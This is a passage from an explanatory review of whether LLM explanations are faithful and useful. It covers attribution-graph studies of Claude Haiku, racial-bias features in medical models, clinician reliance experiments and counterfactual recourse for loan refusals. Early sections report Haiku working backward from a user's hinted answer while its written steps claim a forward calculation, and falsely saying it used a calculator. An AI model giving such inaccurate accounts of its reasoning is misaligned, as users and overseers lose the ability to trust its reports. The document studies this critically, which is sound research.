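The addition-table feature was also active when Haiku hadn't been asked for a sum, such as when it supplied the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku apparently got the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998.

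Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku described carrying because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums by a separate process. Barez and colleagues classify this kind of failure as "lossy, not false", which seems too lenient, because the model's explanation includes carrying a 1 and the graph shows no carrying. A developer who believed the explanation would look for errors caused by a forgotten carry, such as an answer of 85, and would be puzzled by an answer of 98.

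### Working backwards from a hint

In the second case, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4.

The graph showed that features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for 4 ÷ 5, which led to the 0.8. Haiku had worked backward from the answer to the cosine, although its written steps run in the opposite order. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" shifted Haiku's output away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought ended at the new number.

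Haiku didn't always do this. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it actually computing the square root of 64, and it reached 8 whatever answer the user suggested. When it was given the cosine problem without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

A model can write a chain of thought that accurately records its computation on one problem, then make one up on the next in the same confident style. Changing the hint would have revealed its influence without examining the model's internals. But only the graph identified the 0.8 as the invented step, which a reader checking the argument would want to know. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find, and their graph doesn't show why the model used the hint.

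### A diagnosis with a visible middle step

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku had to name one other symptom to ask about and chose visual disturbances.

The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active in Haiku. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits its second candidate, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Haiku's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so in this case the rationale was correct about the main step.

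The results were less clear for a vaguer case than for this textbook one. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain and explained at length that this would help tell heart conditions apart. The features for acute coronary syndrome, one of those conditions, received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other, as a doctor would.

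### Finding race in clinical notes

A developer of medical software may care more about whether race affects thousands of answers than about any single answer. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for representations of race inside two versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with public weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which break the activity at one layer of a model into features.

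They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to phrases like "African American". It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

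Ahsan and Wallace then increased this feature's activity while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activity of the features for white patients hardly changed that share.

They describe this as changing only the patient's race. That is doubtful, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so changing it may have introduced some violence too. The finding is still useful to a developer because it shows that the model links race and crime closely enough for one feature to respond to both. Nobody would learn that from the model's answers to a few test cases.

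Fixing the problem was harder. Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black.

| Condition (model) | Unaltered | Told to avoid stereotypes | Race feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (smaller) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

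Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction here. In a more realistic task, the models read a patient's notes and judged the risk of one of these conditions. Adding "African-American" rather than "white" to the notes raised the larger model's log odds of saying "yes" to fibroids by 0.51 on average, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 62%. Switching off all nine race-related features reduced the gap by only 0.05, which would leave that chance at 61%.

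In three of the five realistic tests, switching off the features made no difference. Telling the model in the prompt not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, though it overcorrected in the cocaine test. The developers would have learned a good deal about the model, but they would have fixed most of the problem with an instruction that any hospital could add to its prompt.

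### Why a located cause can be hard to remove

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed up with clinical concepts in realistic notes, so that no small set of features contains it. An earlier study by Ahsan and other colleagues is consistent with this. According to *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), the study found that information about a patient's race was more spread out in a model than information about gender, which was concentrated in the middle layers. Researchers could reliably change the gender information there and alter later clinical predictions.

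The same problem appears in lending. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model acting as a mortgage underwriter. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with race changed its credit decisions, so race information could affect them. But when the researchers controlled for credit score, income, loan amount and county and searched for features that differed between Black and white applicants, they found none that represented race. A bank that ran only this search might conclude that race did not affect the model's decisions.

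Interventions can mislead in another way too, by seeming to confirm that researchers have found the right concepts when the evidence doesn't show this. In a study of medical triage, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), suppressing concepts related to hazards disrupted 53.2% of the model's correct detections, but suppressing randomly chosen concepts disrupted 61.7%. Interventions can also reverse the direction of a bias, as sometimes happened in *Fairness Pruning* (2026) when the experiments switched off more of the neurons linked to it.

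### Whether a model can report its own internal states

If models could describe their own internals accurately, much of this work would be unnecessary. The belligerence experiment is a small test of whether they can, because the researchers knew what they had changed. They told the models to state the patient's race, then answer yes or no, then give reasons. With the feature turned up, the smaller model called the patient Black in 100% of its outputs and the larger one in 78%. A search for race-related words found none in either model's reasons.

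The altered feature could therefore affect what the models wrote about the patient without appearing in their explanations of the decision. Ahsan and Wallace call these reasons a chain of thought, but the models gave them after answering, so they are self-explanations. A model that had to reason before answering might have done better.

Haiku has internal features that roughly track whether it has the information to answer a question. In conversation, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an invented person, Haiku replies that it doesn't know. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random.

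The mechanism seems to respond to familiarity rather than to knowledge of the particular answer. The familiar name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy weakened Haiku's "can't answer" features, and Haiku attributed to him a famous paper he didn't write. Something similar could happen with an obscure question about a well-known disease, so a doctor shouldn't take the absence of "I don't know" as a sign that the answer is reliable.

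Lindsey and colleagues expect more advanced models to have better self-knowledge. Li and colleagues' work, described earlier, suggests that developers can also train models to have it. Before anyone relied on a trained model's reports, a developer would still have to check at least a sample of them against the model's internals.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight into the model's computation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the findings cover a small fraction of the computation.

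The imitation matches the model only roughly. In a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features and got the same next token on 50% of test prompts, after excluding prompts where the model's prediction was wrong or had a very high probability. The reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The imitation of Haiku had three times as many features but an error of 21.7%. Simplifying a graph to about a tenth of its points then reduces the behaviour explained by roughly another 20%.

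Models use a process called attention to move information from one token to another, and the graphs include the results of this process without explaining them. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it said B because B was the correct option, but not how it had identified that option. This omission matters a great deal for medicine. Most of the medical tests in the previous section used multiple-choice questions, and a long patient record probably raises the same difficulty, since the model has to find the few entries that matter.

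The graphs also show only active features. A doctor who asks why a model never suggested sepsis is asking about features that stayed inactive, and researchers would have to guess which of the millions of inactive ones to examine.

Labour is becoming less of an obstacle. A trained researcher needs one to two hours to make sense of a graph, and longer to test it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had an LLM group the features instead, for 3 to 61 cents per graph. It found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. At 60 cents each, 10,000 graphs would cost $6,000, compared with at least 10,000 hours by hand. But the method's labels were too coarse to recover the known structure of addition. Patel and colleagues also used it to search 1,000 graphs for surprising behaviour, picked ten to review, and found two of interest.

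It is unclear how well any of this applies to the largest models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, reports that several organisations have replicated the method. However, Patel and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of its public tool on models of up to 14 billion, and Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model. The larger reconstruction error for Haiku suggests that bigger models will need much bigger imitations.

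### What a buyer without access can do

A hospital, court or bank that buys access to a commercial model can only send and receive text, so it can't produce an attribution graph or switch off a feature. Explanations of this kind are made for developers (RED explanations, in the terms Herrera borrows from Biecek and Samek), and the buyer depends on the developer to share them.

Buyers can still test a model for bias without examining its internal computation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes audits in which researchers changed only the patient's gender in emergency cases. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the triage decisions changed as a result, depending on which of five proprietary models was tested. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, this kind of test is more useful than a diagram of where the model represents gender, and the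 hospital can repeat it after adding an instruction to the prompt.

A buyer with enough bargaining power could also ask the developer for an internal examination. The examination should use the kind of documents the buyer handles, because features can mean something different in them. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that, in hospital notes, responded to heart valve replacements. The developer should compare each intervention with a random one, as the triage study did, and state how much of the output came from error nodes. The developer should also examine the version the buyer will use. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) cites work on two older models in which the parts responsible for bias moved after further training.

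A finding that race affects the output deserves attention if it passes those checks, much more than a report that the developer looked and found nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problems using their present methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, and the mortgage study shows how a search can miss something that matters.

A bank with its own engineers can also run a model whose weights are public and examine it with public tools. To investigate a disputed refusal, it could rerun the application and intervene on the internal features that seemed to matter. A defendant whose court uses a commercial model cannot do this, because a defence expert would need the exact prompt, the version of the model that processed it, and the developer's cooperation.

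## Experiments with doctors and other professionals who see explanations

Researchers can test whether an LLM's stated reasons improve a doctor's decisions without first establishing whether those reasons are faithful. They show some doctors the answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, then compare the two groups' decisions.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A doctor can get more diagnoses right on average and still rely on a model badly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure appropriate reliance with two rates that they take from Schemmer and colleagues:

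- The adoption rate covers cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. It is the share of these in which the doctor switched to the model's answer.
- The resistance rate covers cases where the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. It is the share of these in which the doctor kept their own answer.

A doctor who always follows the model has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse.

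Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 70 of them and the doctor about 30. With a persuasive explanation, the doctor accepts the model's correct answers 80% of the time instead of 60%, which corrects 14 more mistakes. But the doctor also keeps their own correct answers only 40% of the time instead of 70%, which adds 9 new mistakes. Average accuracy still improves. If the model had been right about 30 patients and the doctor about 70, the same explanation would have corrected 6 mistakes and added 21, so average accuracy would have fallen.

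Researchers can calculate these rates only if doctors answer once before they see the advice. Many experiments collect a single answer and count how often it matches the model's, which exaggerates how much doctors defer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 consultations with virtual patients. In some, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

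The assistant did raise the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right, from 62% to 75%. No doctor saw the suggestions without the rationales, so the study can't show what the rationales contributed. At least one of its authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Good advice that doctors leave unused

The best-known early trial, from 2024, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for those without GPT-4, and the difference wasn't significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 could ask it to explain itself as often as they liked, but they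 still scored far lower than GPT-4 alone. The trial didn't vary the explanations, so we can't tell from it whether better ones would have helped.

Doctors benefited more from AI in later trials. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, though the physicians took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial showed that a doctor with AI reliably does better than the AI alone.

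Other experiments looked at the effects of bad advice. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. They also cite Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even though they had taken a course in AI literacy.

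### Whether an explanation adds anything to the answer

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, varied the explanation itself. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a medical journal, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

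The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without an LLM. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought that ended in one diagnosis.

| What the group saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no LLM (percentage points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
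|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The group that saw a chain of thought was also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the group that saw a single diagnosis, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. But this group had better advice as well as a fuller explanation, because GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought and about 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Each case accounts for 5 points of a group's accuracy, so the extra right answer could explain a good part of the 7.2-point difference, though probably not all of it.

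Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of more accurate advice. A regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured the chain of thought. However, when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They argue that this excludes the cases where LLM support made the most difference. That may be true, but some formats gave better advice than others in the excluded cases, so a benefit that appears only in those cases can't be attributed to the explanation. With fewer than 20 cases left, the analysis could also have missed a real effect.

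Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, avoided this problem by using the same diagnostic model for everyone and changing only the explanation. They showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions with diagnoses from an image classifier that was right about 79% of the time. Some doctors saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered, a set of similar images, or GPT-4V's written reasons for the diagnosis. GPT-4V was explaining another system's output, so its reasons did not necessarily match what the classifier had computed.

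The doctors' accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points with the diagnosis alone and by about 18 with GPT-4V's text. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but the 8-point difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the text did any harm. Doctors also had a better sense of when they were right with the text than without AI. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI.

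Explanations can help specialists a little. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% accurate when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that chains of thought helped the radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. The comparison with the list of five diagnoses supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with a chain of thought (30%) as with almost no explanation (25–31%). The 30% figure comes from only four cases. It also doesn't measure how well the radiologists resisted GPT-4's mistakes, because they gave one answer each and some might have made the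 same mistake without its help.

Radiologists who saw five diagnoses followed wrong advice most often. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what it omits. The cases GPT-4 got wrong in this format may also have been harder ones that the radiologists would have struggled with anyway.

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 623 people with no medical training had to decide whether a mole was melanoma. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classifier was right about 10 of them. The table shows how the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

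| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text made people more likely to follow the classifier whether or not it was right. Their average accuracy still rose because the classifier was right so often. If the effects in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate with the text than with the bare diagnosis as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise that the text makes users more accurate, although it also makes the classifier's mistakes more damaging.

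Wrong advice hardly changed the primary care doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. But these doctors named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

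The doctors were also less independent when they saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer. Seeing it first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right, and the increase was largest with GPT-4V's text, at 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

Doctors can also improve on wrong advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and treatment advice from a model that wasn't an LLM. They varied the form of the advice but not its explanation. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, although following every recommendation would have been optimal in only 31.8%. When the recommendation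 was poor, they often did well by choosing a treatment close to it, such as one with a slightly different amount of fluid.

The physicians chose optimal treatments 47.1% of the time without AI, which wasn't significantly different from 56.3%. Several wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me". Adoption and resistance rates wouldn't capture this influence, because they record only whether a doctor takes the model's answer or keeps their own.

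### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues studied explanations that doctors can check against sources outside the model. Their system, CORA, retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and an LLM uses them to write an answer with citations. In their experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

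The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance rate | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

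When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions. This is worrying, but the two resistance rates rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. The citations may also have mattered less than the table suggests, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been readier to think that a passage supported it.

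It is also hard to tell what caused the gain in accuracy, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations and no group reconsidered its own answers without help.

It was reasonable for the physicians to trust answers that seemed well supported. The table covers 219 disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right. Where a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23. Where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was still right more often, in 50 compared with the physician's 25. Always following CORA would have produced 171 right answers in these disagreements, while the physicians reached 141. However, it would also have reduced the resistance rate to zero, leaving physicians unable to catch any of CORA's mistakes.

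Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, got more encouraging results from links to sources. They asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions and showed them answers from an invented LLM that was right half the time. They randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links, both or neither.

| The LLM's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
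|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which helps to explain why participants who saw a bare answer agreed more often with the wrong ones.)

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The links led to real, mostly accurate web pages, so a participant who opened one could discover that an answer was wrong. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study saw only passages that CORA had cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and were told not to look anything up elsewhere. If a system retrieves a passage that is about the right disease but doesn't settle the question, it can easily make a wrong answer look well founded.

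People also have to open the links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened them only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the LLM was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of the difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links.

### Claims that a doctor can check against the patient

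An unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor, because the doctor can check its claims against the patient. If an LLM writes that a tumour is probably benign because its edge is smooth, but the scan shows a ragged edge, the radiologist has a reason to think again. The explanation might also mention something on the scan that the radiologist had overlooked.

Such checks can expose wrong answers only if explanations of wrong answers contain visible faults more often than explanations of right ones. In the material that Kim and colleagues used, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One gave "yes" as the answer to whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

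In this set, a contradiction in the explanation meant the answer was wrong, however the LLM had produced it. The lack of a contradiction was much less informative, because 12 of the remaining 21 answers (57%) were right, compared with 50% before any check. Participants made some use of this clue, agreeing with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

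The radiologists don't seem to have benefited much from checking the explanations against the scans. They followed GPT-4's right diagnoses slightly more often when the chain of thought was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%). In the other two formats, they followed wrong diagnoses more often when the explanation was also wrong than when it was right. These comparisons involve different cases, so they prove little, but one would expect the opposite if the radiologists had tested each step.

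Whether a claim can be checked also depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented a sign in the photographs. More often, it cited a sign that was ambiguous or only partly present, such as a mismatch between the two halves of a mole. A layperson can agree that the mole is a little uneven, but judging whether it is uneven enough to matter takes training.

Checks like these can't reveal a cause that the explanation leaves out, such as a diagnosis copied from a referral letter, and users may not expect such gaps. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people while they used ChatGPT, and nine took the reasons it gave as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer.

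*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that developers shouldn't present chains of thought as explanations until they are faithful, useful and able to make people reject more wrong outputs. It also notes that people may accept a wrong answer even when its explanation is faithful. In a study it cites, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't".

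Faithfulness seems too strict a requirement when a doctor treats the explanation as an argument and can examine the patient. But it is reasonable to ask for evidence that explanations lead people to reject more wrong answers, and Spitzer and colleagues' results don't provide it. A hospital could run its own test before buying a system. Its doctors would record a diagnosis, see the model's advice with or without the explanation, and answer again. The cases would need to include enough wrong advice to measure how often doctors reject it. The hospital would need to repeat the test when the model changes. GPT-4, GPT-4V and Llama-4 Scout (the model behind CORA's answers in the experiment) are all older than the models a hospital would buy now.

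### Judges, lawyers and loan officers

None of these experiments involved judges, lawyers or loan officers. The study of 181 recruiters described earlier tested professionals outside medicine, but it compared systems that differed in accuracy, not in their explanations.

Some of the medical findings probably apply to law and lending too. A lawyer can look up a case that an LLM cites, and a loan officer can check a missed payment against the credit file, much as a radiologist checks a claim against a scan. But the loan officer has no comparable way to check whether the missed payment makes this applicant likely to default. Loan officers may find such claims as persuasive as people without medical training found GPT-4V's remarks about moles.

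Appropriate reliance would also be harder to measure in these fields, because researchers have to know when the advice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues were able to use cases with an established diagnosis. An experiment with loan officers would have to use approved loans, which leaves out the people most affected by mistaken refusals. In sentencing, people may not agree on a right answer. Researchers could begin with narrower legal tasks, such as deciding whether a precedent still applies.

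An applicant may be better placed than the loan officer to check a claim in a loan decision. The applicant knows whether a missed payment was the bank's mistake, or whether a debt belongs to someone with a similar name. The officer can only compare the explanation with the file, which may contain the same error.

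## Tests of whether an explanation lets a person reverse a refusal

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, and she comes back a year later with a higher one. If the lender refuses her again, the explanation did not help her reverse the refusal, however convincing it was. Researchers can run this test of recourse in seconds by changing the facts an explanation cites and repeating the decision. A separate test, for contestation, is whether the explanation would help her show that the first refusal was a mistake.

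### The nearest application that succeeds

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactuals so that they could understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have accepted one who earned £45,000. Their method searches for the altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and gets the desired score, y′:

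arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score and d is the distance between the two applications. The first term penalises the altered application for missing the desired score, and the second penalises it for differing from the original. The software finds the x′ that makes the sum smallest, raises λ to give the first term more weight, and repeats until the score is close enough.

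The result depends on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = the sum over all facts k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much fact k typically varies between people. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, and that the applicant would succeed either by earning £15,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. The income change has a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5 and the debt change 4,000/2,000 = 2, so the software recommends earning more. If it measured distance in plain pounds, it would recommend paying off the debt, which most people would find easier than raising their pay by half.

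Wachter and colleagues found a more extreme case in a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With an unweighted distance, the nearest change that would give this student an average prediction was to raise the grade average to 8.4, far outside the normal range. With the weighted distance, the nearest change was to raise the exam score to 34.9 and leave the grade average the same.

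Which counterfactual is "nearest" therefore depends on a judgement about which changes are easy, and no formula can determine what is easy for a particular person. Wachter and colleagues accept this and call their distance measure a first choice to refine for each task. They suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

The method also treats facts as independent. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 will have spent no time in the new job, which may count against her. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to search instead for the action that takes the least effort, using a model of how one fact affects others. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use such models. They argue that accurate ones are hard to build, and that independence is a sensible assumption for someone checking a file for errors, because a clerk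 can mistype an income without changing anything else. This supports the assumption when a person contests a decision, but not when she seeks recourse by changing her circumstances.

### A true reason that doesn't help

A different problem arises when an applicant is ineligible for more than one reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in, and either one makes it ineligible. Given the rules and the application, Google's Gemma-4-12B correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will turn it down because of the home.

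Arunkumar says an explanation has "recourse validity" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. (A student refused one kind of grant hasn't reversed the refusal by applying for another.) The cited facts must include at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. In symbols, let R₁, …, Rₙ be the independent reasons, each a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal, and let C be the cited facts, leaving out those that define the request. The explanation gives recourse exactly when

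C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n.

For the family, R₁ = {assets}, R₂ = {home} and C = {assets}. C and R₂ share no facts, so R₂ stays in place whatever the family does about its assets. If the explanation had cited both facts, the family could have dealt with both. Even then, the family might have struggled to act on both, because selling the home brings in money that could put them back over the asset limit.

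Knowing one reason for a refusal is enough to reverse it if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. For example, suppose a lender refuses self-employed people who have no accounts or who want more than £20,000. If an applicant takes a salaried job, neither rule applies.

### How often models leave out a reason that matters

Arunkumar tested 20 LLMs on seven rule systems. Three were simplified versions of US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four controlled access to documents and code or checked software before it ran. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, citing only one of them was almost never enough to show how to reverse it. The models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another LLM listed the facts each explanation cited, and software calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. When Arunkumar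 labelled 200 explanations by hand, the verdict was the same for 95% of them.

The LLMs were given a set of rules and explained a decision that followed from those rules, not one of their own. This makes the test unusually clean, because anyone can calculate every reason for the refusal. It also means that the failures don't come from a model's poor access to its own workings.

The table shows how often the explanations gave recourse.

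| Independent reasons | 11 small open models | The same models, told to name every rule | 4 open models with reasoning turned on | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Stronger models gave recourse much more often. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 99% of the refusals selected for having several reasons, compared with 23% for Gemma-3-12B. Turning on reasoning raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. The last row covers only 34 refusals, but in every group recourse became less common as the number of reasons increased.

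Checking whether an explanation is correct would not have caught the failures. Arunkumar measures how well a check separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting a tie as half. A perfect check gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. If 88% of the explanations that give recourse pass a check, and so do 90% of those that don't, the AUROC is 0.49, which is no better than chance.

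Arunkumar found that figure for refusals with several reasons, when the check was whether the explanation named a reason that had triggered the refusal. For refusals with one reason, the same check scored 0.93 on the small models' explanations. LLM judges asked whether the reasons were correct did little better than the first figure, scoring 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored only 0.67.

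These results show that a lender or agency could check all its letters for accuracy, find nothing wrong, and still lead people to fix the wrong thing. They don't show how often real applicants get useless explanations, because Arunkumar counted every combination of facts equally, and real applications may have several independent problems much less often than those combinations do.

### What helped

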